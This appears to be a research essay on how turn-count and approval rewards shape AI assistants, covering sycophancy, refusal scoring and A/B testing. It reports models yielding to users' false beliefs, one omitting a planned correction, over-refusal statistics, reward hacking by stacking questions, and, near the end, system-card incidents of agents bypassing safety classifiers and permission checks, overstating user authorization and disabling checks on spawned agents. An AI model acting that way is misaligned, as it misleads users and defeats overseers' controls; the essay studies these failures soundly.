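Users in the public logs corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Some of these cases involved bugs that no question would have prevented, and in others users had changed their minds. Comparing the 46% with the 3% of turns in which Claude Code asked something therefore doesn't show that it should ask far more.

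*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how many of these problems a question might have prevented. The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of the same public logs, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of those episodes. In 44% of these misreadings, the request had left out something important, as when a developer asked for pagination and got a page that scrolled endlessly instead of numbered pages.

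Together, these figures mean that in about 12% of the episodes the agent misread an incomplete request, which is the kind of problem a clarifying question is meant to prevent. This estimate is rough because the model's labels for causes matched human experts' labels only 72% of the time, but it still suggests that Claude Code asks too rarely in some situations. In the same logs, however, some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop.

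Logs like these omit many of the most important cases. Tang and colleagues could identify a problem only if the developer complained in the conversation, so they missed developers who silently rewrote the code. The public logs include a session only if the developer saves some of the resulting work to the project, so they would omit developers who gave up because the assistant asked too many questions or guessed wrong.

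Judging whether a question was necessary is harder still, because a log rarely records what the agent would have done without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The user's answer doesn't settle whether a question was necessary either. Suppose 100 users make the Friday request, and the assistant asks each of them which meeting to move. Sixty choose the budget review, which it would have moved anyway. The assistant was right to ask all 100, because it couldn't have known which users would choose the budget review and each invitation included a dozen colleagues, but a reviewer might still mark those sixty questions as wasted.

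## Pushback: does agreeing shorten the conversation?

An objection can add more than one turn, because the user may dispute it. Suppose the supplier's contract lapses on Monday, but the user believes it renews automatically and asks the assistant to move Friday's supplier call to next week. If the assistant moves the call and agrees that there is no hurry, the conversation ends after one turn with a satisfied user. If it first warns her about Monday, she may reply that the contract has always renewed. The assistant then quotes the clause, she decides to keep the call on Friday, and the assistant confirms, for a total of three turns.

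Now suppose that one user in ten leaves after the first objection and the rest accept the correction. The 20-point reward gives these averages:

| Who decides whether the task succeeded | Penalty per turn | Agreeing | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, as the conversation ends | None | 20 | 18 |
| The user, as the conversation ends | 1 point | 19 | 15.2 |
| The developer, after checking the contract on Monday | None | 0 | 18 |
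| The developer, after checking the contract on Monday | 1 point | −1 | 15.2 |

If the user decides, agreeing scores higher even without a turn penalty, because some users leave when the assistant contradicts them. The penalty widens the gap from 2 points to 3.8. If nobody left, both replies would score 20 without the penalty; with it, agreeing would score 19 and correcting 17. If the developer waits until Monday, correcting scores much higher with or without the penalty.

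Optimizing for few turns is a different pressure from optimizing for approval, although people often treat them as one. It favours whatever finishes soonest, even if users complain, whereas optimizing for approval favours whatever users like, however long it takes. Most research on sycophancy manipulates or measures approval, so it supports the claim about turn counts only indirectly.

### What users approve of

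Approval is the better-documented cause, and it contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, trace the evidence to a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that models gave up correct answers when users challenged them, and that human preference data can favour replies that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. A reward model trained on such data can learn the same preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process mathematically, using a reward based on people's rankings of replies rather than on the number of turns.

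Later experiments tested what agreement does to users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behaviour 51% of the time on average. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who were endorsed felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and were 13% more inclined to use the AI again.

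A developer who relied on those ratings would choose the assistant that left people less willing to apologize. The experiment can't show which assistant would score better on turn count, because every conversation lasted eight turns. It also had no neutral assistant, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of disapproval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral assistant. They had 500 people talk through a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, for three turns each, and then choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. User-effort surveys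 measure something close to "easiest to talk to", so they may favour agreement even when the number of turns is the same, as it was here.

People seem to want agreement only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before deciding, some talked to an ordinary chatbot and some to one told to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect in either direction.

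Naveed and Fain found a similar limit when 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the default model, two were told to be sycophantic, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Participants rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, but they rated the objective version lower, with an average satisfaction of 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the default. In a separate test, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers right, the default with 59.6% and the most sycophantic with 8.7%.

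These results suggest that default models are already about as agreeable as users want. If so, optimizing for user approval would do little to make them more sycophantic, but a developer who tried to make them correct users more often would still lose approval. The loss may be partly due to tone, since Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree. Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, after the company added training data on relationship guidance.

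The harm done by agreeing is easiest to measure in tasks with a right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students spent 10 to 15 minutes trying to fix each of two faulty machine-learning programs, after writing down what they thought was wrong. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with an ordinary chatbot and 5% with a sycophantic one. Results varied widely between students, but the difference is too large to explain by chance.

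An assistant can also mislead people without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule, which was that the numbers had to be even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among people who used a default chatbot. The chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the rule the user already had in mind.

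### How long a model holds out

Several tests count how many turns of disagreement pass before a model gives up a correct answer. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which has 500 conversations of five turns each. It records the turn at which the model first abandons the expected position and how many times it changes sides. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, points out that the user in SYCON-Bench never offers a valid reason to change, so a model that ignored good arguments would score as well as one that ignored only bad ones.

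Five turns may also be too few. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models against a simulated user that is sure of a false belief, never gives it up, and answers each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The table shows the results for 100 questions based on a factual mistake. A model yields when it states the false belief as true. The last column counts a conversation in which the model never yielded as 25 turns.

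| Model | Yielded within 5 turns | Yielded within 25 turns | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 14.7 |

The figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. On another 100 questions, which rested on stereotypes, the models held out better but still yielded in 20% to 62% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra never yielded on these within five turns but did in 20% of cases within 25, so a five-turn test would have given it a perfect score.

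Models mostly yielded despite having the correct answer. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the turns in which the model yielded. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro maintained that the sensors detect metal until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user. In its reasoning, it had called agreement a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

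SPINE also ends conversations early when the model agrees. By design, the conversation stops as soon as the model yields, and nothing else can end it before turn 25. Suppose a developer used such conversations for training, with the 20-point reward and the simulated user's satisfaction as the measure of success. A model that yielded on turn 6 would earn 14 points, while one that stayed correct for all 25 turns would earn −25. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but any simulated user that can't be persuaded creates the same incentive to yield on a smaller scale.

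Counting changed answers can overstate the effect of pressure, because models also change their answers without pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by giving the model a verdict to defend and comparing two follow-up messages. One states an opposing opinion, and the other says only that the user has been looking at the question again. Only the additional changes after the opposing opinion count as giving in. At the end of the first stage of its training, before any preference training, the open model OLMo-3 7B had a 46% average chance of abandoning its verdict after the neutral message.

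These tests measure how readily models yield, not why. None of them compares models trained with and without a turn penalty.

### Are agreeable conversations shorter?

If flattery keeps people talking, a turn penalty would discourage it. The main evidence that flattery prolongs conversations is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot presented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Conversations also tended to go on longer after the chatbot told users that they or their ideas were very important.

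These are correlations in a small group of extreme cases, and a user who is already attached to a chatbot may both talk for longer and prompt more of these messages. It is also unclear how a turn count would apply to these conversations, since someone who talks to a chatbot for company has no task to finish. A penalty on total conversation length would discourage this kind of flattery, but a penalty that stops once a task is done would not.

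Experiments that compare more and less agreeable assistants have found no clear difference in conversation length. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people could stop before the limit of seven exchanges. They averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective version, 3.38 with the default, and 3.41 and 3.28 with the two sycophantic ones. This order roughly fits the turn-count argument, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Even if they were real, a penalty of one point per turn would lower the objective version's score by only 0.29 points relative to the most sycophantic one. A second study, in which 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, found no significant difference either.

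Both studies required a certain number of exchanges, which may have hidden some of the effect. The policy discussions also had no task that the assistant could finish sooner by agreeing. A request to move a call is different, because the assistant can finish it at once by going along with the user's mistake.

Disagreement may not give users much more to read or write. Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, compared chatbots that reinforced people's views, opposed them or gave both sides. In the first part of the experiment, people wrote an average of 138, 151 and 128 words respectively, and the differences were not significant. The chatbots' messages came to 679, 605 and 1,028 words. An effort score based on word count would therefore treat agreement and opposition about equally, but would penalize the balanced chatbot for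 giving people more to read.

Logs of ordinary use give some evidence that correcting people takes longer than agreeing with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among users who replied, 20.5% disputed the assistant's response when it had challenged their belief, compared with 8.2% when it had endorsed it. However, users were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge.

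Huang then had language models write the user's next message and compared their messages with the real ones. The table covers the two replies an assistant can give to a mistaken user. Another language model judged who was right.

| The assistant's reply to a mistaken user | Real users who disputed it | Simulated users (GPT-6 Luna) who disputed it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the mistake | 12.2% | 58.1% |
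| Correctly challenges it | 19.3% | 21.1% |

Real users disputed the assistant's reply more often when it correctly challenged their mistake than when it endorsed the mistake. If each dispute adds one turn, the difference is only 0.07 turns per conversation, on top of any turn the correction itself takes. The simulated user did the reverse, often objecting when the assistant agreed with the false belief the simulated user was supposed to hold, as if it were checking facts instead of playing a part. A turn penalty could therefore teach an assistant to agree with mistaken people but correct this simulated user. Three of the other simulators Huang tried, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, reacted to disagreement more like real users.

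The comparison is limited because the endorsements and challenges come from different conversations, and differences in topic or user may explain some of the gap. Huang also selected very clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of users disputed what the assistant said.

Agreement may also leave people with less to talk about. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had discussed the matter enough, though the effect was small. In the same research, people preferred to continue with the sycophantic AI when they had a choice, so agreement might shorten a conversation but still lead to more conversations.

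Shorter conversations could even reduce sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the pressure to agree grows as a model gets more turns and more chances to reconsider. SPINE's results also show that a model that finishes in two turns has fewer opportunities to give in than one that argues for ten. But finishing early helps only if the model corrects the user in those two turns.

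A turn penalty probably favours agreement when a user wants something done and the assistant can do it straight away. There is little direct evidence for this, however, and agreeing seems to affect the length of a conversation much less than it affects users' approval. In open-ended conversation, the penalty may well discourage flattery.

### Separating the two pressures

An experiment could settle much of this. A developer would train two copies of the same model, one with a turn penalty and one without, and give both the same reward for approval. The penalty might still change how much people like the model, so the developer should save versions throughout training and compare pairs with equal average ratings. Any remaining difference in how often they correct users would be hard to attribute to a difference in approval.

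The training would have to cover whole conversations, because replies scored after one turn would all receive the same turn penalty. However, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that a model trained on whole conversations still learned to exploit its reward, for example by stacking several questions in one reply. A turn penalty would strengthen the incentive to do this, so the developer should check for it.

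The test would need three kinds of request. In the first, the user's plan should rest on a false belief, like the one about the supplier's contract, and the assistant should correct her and hold to the correction if she merely repeats herself. In the second, the plan should be sound, so that an assistant that objects to everything doesn't score well. In the third, the user should answer the objection with a good reason, such as a signed renewal the assistant hasn't seen, and the assistant should change its mind. A neutral follow-up in some conversations would show how often the assistant changes its mind for no reason. Real people should play the user in at least part of the test, given how differently Huang's simulated user behaved.

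The test would also have to be large. If the model without the penalty corrects 60% of false beliefs, detecting a fall to 55% would take about 1,500 such requests for each version. The developer should also repeat the training several times, because two runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different models.

If the assistant trained with a penalty for extra turns corrected fewer false beliefs, the penalty itself would be reducing pushback. If it corrected just as many in fewer turns, perhaps by quoting the contract in its first reply, the penalty would have improved it. The assistant might also learn to act first and mention the problem later in the same turn. That warning would be no help if the user couldn't undo the action, so graders should record whether each warning came before or after the action.

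## Refusal: how declining a request is scored

An assistant can object to a plan and still carry it out, but if it refuses, the user doesn't get the result. The effect on its score depends on whether the evaluator counts the refusal as a failure, excludes it from the count, or accepts it as the correct outcome.

### Three ways to record a refusal

Suppose an airline's assistant gets 100 requests, and the airline's policy forbids 10 of them, such as refunds on non-refundable tickets. System X completes all 100. System Y declines the 10 forbidden requests and 5 permitted ones, and completes the other 85.

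| How the evaluator records refusals | System X | System Y | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 100% | 85% | X |
| Left out of the count | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| As correct if policy forbids the request | 90% | 95% | Y |

The first row is the completion rate, and the last is the share of requests each system handled correctly. The middle row leaves out refused requests, so Y gets 100% for completing the other 85. A system that refused 99 requests and completed one would also get 100%. If the evaluator instead left out the 10 forbidden requests, X would lead by 100% to 94%, because all its mistakes were on those requests.

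If every request takes one turn, a turn penalty doesn't change these rankings, and the pressure against refusing comes from how success is defined. Under the 20-point reward, X leads by 19 points to 16 if refusals count as failures, but Y leads by 18 to 17 if correct refusals count as successes.

Correct handling is the fairest of the three scores, but it weights forbidden refunds and needless refusals equally. X paid out ten forbidden refunds, while Y turned away five customers it should have helped. Y did better unless a needless refusal is more than twice as harmful as a forbidden refund.

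The ranking also depends on how common forbidden requests are. Y refuses one in 18 permitted requests. At that rate, if fewer than one request in 19 (about 5%) were forbidden, X would handle more requests correctly than Y, even though X never refuses anything. Reporting the two error rates separately is therefore safer. X completed 100% of the forbidden requests and refused none of the permitted ones, while Y completed none of the forbidden requests and refused 5.6% of the permitted ones. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models know when to decline a question about documents they have been given, reports false refusals and missed refusals separately.

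### What users think of refusals

Refusals score badly when users decide what counts as a success. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' replies to their prompt and choose the better one. It distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite law, morality or safety, from technical refusals, which cite something the model can't do or doesn't know. It also separates both from disclaimers, which mention such a concern but still attempt an answer.

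| Type of reply | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | n/a |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

These votes don't show whether the refusals were justified, and many probably weren't. OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, which included requests for jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users were more forgiving when the tool had flagged the prompt, but even then ethical refusals lost more than three times as often as they won. A model trained on such votes would learn to refuse less often, whether or not refusing was justified.

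Language models acting as judges are more lenient toward refusals than human raters are. On the same kind of comparison, ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore weaken the pressure against refusing, though a lenient judge isn't necessarily better at telling which refusals were right.

People can prefer a wrong answer to none even when they suspect it is wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, a few refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Average satisfaction was 3.38 out of 5 among people who saw no refusals, although half the answers they saw were false, and 3.21 among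 people who saw two refusals with reasons.

Refusing didn't make people trust the system more either, since they rated its other answers as no more accurate. But the participants hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing by believing a false answer. Someone who acts on a wrong answer about medicine or tax might well wish the assistant had declined.

### Wording, and what users do next

Explanations make refusals more acceptable, but they help less when refusals are more frequent. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, adding a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when two of the 18 replies were refusals. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

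In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people a reason for making each request, harmless or malicious, and showed them one of five kinds of reply. People liked full compliance best whatever the reason, which is a reason not to use their ratings to decide when an assistant should refuse. Their next preference was general information without the details needed to act on it, which reduced positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The reward models the researchers tested often ranked this kind of partial help last.

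One drawback is that the partial replies in this experiment were deliberately vague and never said the assistant was withholding anything. A user might not realize the assistant had declined, and a log might record the task as completed. The labelling rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) count a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user requested. That seems the right way to score such replies, and an assistant that gives partial help should also say what it has left out.

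Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether a refusal makes people leave, which ratings don't show. The study used the randomness in models' replies. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant a nearly identical one in another, so comparing what users do next is close to an experiment. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group studied, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. There was no clear effect in the other six.

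Adjusting for what people requested makes a large difference. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, once Kireyev compared similar requests. People who make risky requests tend to send fewer messages anyway. The results come from sites popular with enthusiasts, and the newest model among the 13 combinations is GPT-4.1-mini, so the effect of a refusal may be different for today's products.

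These departures shorten conversations and could improve the score if the company counts silent departures as successes. But refusals can also lengthen conversations. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of non-blank messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. A turn penalty would then lower the assistant's score each time it refused again, as it would for an assistant that kept correcting a stubborn user.

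Refusals also don't seem to determine which models people use. *User preferences for large language model refusals* used votes from the same site, now called LMArena, and found that proprietary models refuse more than open ones but give better answers and have larger market shares.

### Agent tests with forbidden requests

Some tests of agents check what the agent did instead of relying on users' opinions. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks for help with a flight or a shop order, and the agent has to follow a written policy. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the expected state. If the policy forbids the request, the expected state is usually an unchanged database, so the agent succeeds by refusing and fails if it issues a forbidden refund. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that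 the test's successor, τ²-bench, has many tasks where the agent should refuse.

This check is weak because an agent can leave a database unchanged without understanding the request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. It passed whenever the task required no change to the database and no particular information in the reply. Its airline score is higher than those the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives for GPT-5 at its medium setting (30%) and o3 (20%), though lower than the score for Claude Opus 4.1 (54%).

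Adding a turn penalty would make this problem worse, because it could reward an agent for giving up. Under the 20-point reward, an agent that passes 38% of tasks with one empty reply earns 6.6 points on average. An agent that passes 54% earns 10.8 points minus its average number of turns, so it scores lower than the do-nothing agent if it averages more than 4.2 turns, which isn't many for a conversation about changing a flight.

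The τ²-bench reward also requires the agent to tell the customer certain facts, according to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which adapts the airline test. The reward is the product of a database check and a check on those facts, so failing either gives zero. An agent can therefore no longer pass by staying silent when the task requires it to state a fact. In *AppSci-Bench*, a language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its verdict doesn't count toward the final score. An agent that skipped a required identity check could get full marks if the database ended up correct.

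τ²-bench also has telecom tasks, in which the agent guides customers through fixing their own devices. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that the main failure on these tasks is giving up too early. An agent that did nothing would presumably do very badly on them, so a test that also includes tasks where the agent should decline is harder to pass by always acting or always declining.

Tests of agents that use websites have a different method, completion under policy, which counts a task only if the agent both finished it and broke no rules. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) gives the formula:

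$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \times P_i$$

In *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a task counts as completed under policy only if the agent finishes it and follows the policy. Three web agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% under policy, so about 38% of their completed tasks broke at least one rule. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% when one policy applied to 7.1% when five or more did.

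This measure gives no credit for forbidden completions or for correct refusals. System X completed all 100 airline requests but loses credit for 10 that broke policy, so it scores 90%. System Y followed the policy every time but completed only 85 requests, so it scores 85% and still ranks below X. The formula works well if every task has a permitted solution. If some tasks have none, the evaluator has to count declining them as completion, which would raise Y's score to 95%.

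### Needless refusals are failures too

System Y's five needless refusals are real failures. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. A developer who looked only at false answers would have chosen that model despite its refusals.

Over-refusal tests give models harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the two best-known tests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and its creators found that models often refused because of individual words. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a language model to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals.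 The over-refusal rate is the share of replies in the last two groups. Counting indirect refusals stops a model from improving its score by being evasive.

Leading models now do well on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on thousands of such prompts and found the classic sets nearly saturated, meaning they leave little room for improvement. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 system card, which describes the model's tests and risks.

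Models with low refusal rates on these tests may still refuse needlessly in specialized work. The study of legal prompts found that small models, of the kind an organization might run on its own computers, refused more often when the prompt invoked a legal authority. A court clerk might therefore be refused more often if she explains why she needs an answer.

Developers can also train directly against over-refusal. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward for replies to harmless prompts is the average of a helpfulness score and a score for not refusing. The paper also rates the severity of refusals on a scale up to 5. A reply that declines the exact request but offers a useful, safe alternative gets 2, while one that blocks related safe requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation gets 5. With a scale like this, a developer could see that an assistant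 had become more helpful even if it declined just as many requests.

### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 using safe completions, an attempt to avoid the choice between complying and refusing. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply fully or refuse, so the wording could matter more than the content. The researchers gave o3, an earlier model, two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. GPT-5 declined to give the details even when the request read like an engineering problem, but it suggested sources of official guidance and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

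The training teaches the model three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a reply is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $h_i$ is its helpfulness and $s_i$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect.

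| Reply to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer that seriously violates the policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with a reason and a safe alternative | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The model has a strong incentive to offer an alternative, because a bare refusal earns no more than a dangerous answer. But when the model is unsure whether a full answer would violate the policy, these numbers reward the full answer more on average than the alternative as long as the chance of a serious violation is below 50%. That threshold is far too high for a topic like weapons, so a developer might prefer to make the reward for serious violations negative.

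OpenAI's results don't suggest that this caused many problems. The researchers trained two models that differed only in that one had refusal training and the other safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy or the models' names, rated the replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Chosen as more helpful |
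|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence, since o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. The human ratings are also more convincing than the automated helpfulness scores, which rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. The rubric gives every hard refusal the lowest mark, so a model that adds safety advice or an alternative is bound to score higher. Automated grading found that the matched model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

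Safe completions fit well with a turn count because the user gets something useful in the first reply, but they don't remove the need to refuse. OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal if the user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Some actions also can't be made partly safe. An airline's assistant could offer a voucher instead of a forbidden refund, but it can't safely pay out half of the refund.

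### Agents that exceed what the user authorized

An agent that reaches a permission block can stop and report it or look for a way around it. A completion score counts stopping as a failure and a workaround that finishes the task as a success.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare incidents in which the model took reckless, excessive measures to complete a difficult task. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki article on the model, describes an agent that was supposed to end one evaluation job but ended all of them, despite explicit warnings to be careful. Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with permission checks disabled.

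Such incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. That could still mean dozens per million completions, and monitoring may miss some. Mythos 5.1 did improve in some ways, and was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions.

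These findings don't establish that rewards for completing tasks are to blame. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview findings, Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to solve users' tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing hidden goals. This explains the model's aim but doesn't identify a completion reward as the cause. OpenAI's comparison of two finished models can't isolate the effect of a reward either. Cursor had better evidence when it traced Composer's needless questions to the reward for edits. The experiment with two copies of a model, proposed above for pushback, would also work here if only one copy earned credit for stopping at a permission block.

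## What A/B tests of assistants can and cannot see

An A/B test assigns users to versions of an assistant at random, so it can establish that a new version shortens conversations. It is much worse at establishing why, and whether a drop in turns is good or bad depends on the reason.

### From a measure to a decision

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to ship. A team first checks that the data are sound, for example that the two groups have the expected sizes. It then looks at the main measure, which has to respond within a short test but also indicate whether users will be satisfied in the long run. Next, it checks the guardrail metrics. In principle, a change that makes these worse can't ship, whatever the main measure shows. In practice, teams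 accept small losses, such as slightly slower page loads, but generally not large ones.

Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, describes how Microsoft's search engine wanted to let advertisers put extra links under their ads to raise revenue per user without harming engagement. The links raised revenue but made the engagement measures worse, probably because the ads took up more of the page. Bing then showed fewer ads per search to save space. Users were no worse off, and the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year. If Bing had measured only revenue, it would have shipped the first version despite the harm to engagement.

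An assistant's developer could use turns to success as the main measure, with guardrails for mistakes and complaints. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field experiment with a sales agent called Javo, set a margin for each of its guardrails. The share of orders returned could be at most half a percentage point higher than among shoppers without the agent, and no unauthorized offers were allowed. Javo stayed within every margin. Returns and cancellations are good guardrails because they happen after the conversation, when the customer has had time to discover a mistake.

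Javo's conversations had a median of eight messages, compared with six for an agent built on a leading general model. Javo asked about the customer's needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for the other agent. The other agent also made unsupported claims almost four times as often, but a team that chose the agent with shorter conversations would have picked it over Javo.

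### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

A bad main measure can make a failure look like a success. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing test in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more ads, which were now more useful relative to the results. Bing's executives tracked its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by Bing's own goals.

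To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The total number of queries in an A/B test of a search engine is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of the test fixes the number of users, so a change to the search engine can affect only the other two numbers. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should fall, but only if people still complete their tasks, since they can also search less because they gave up. If a bug raised queries per session by 15% and lowered sessions per user by 4%, total queries would still rise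 by about 10%. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its main measure.

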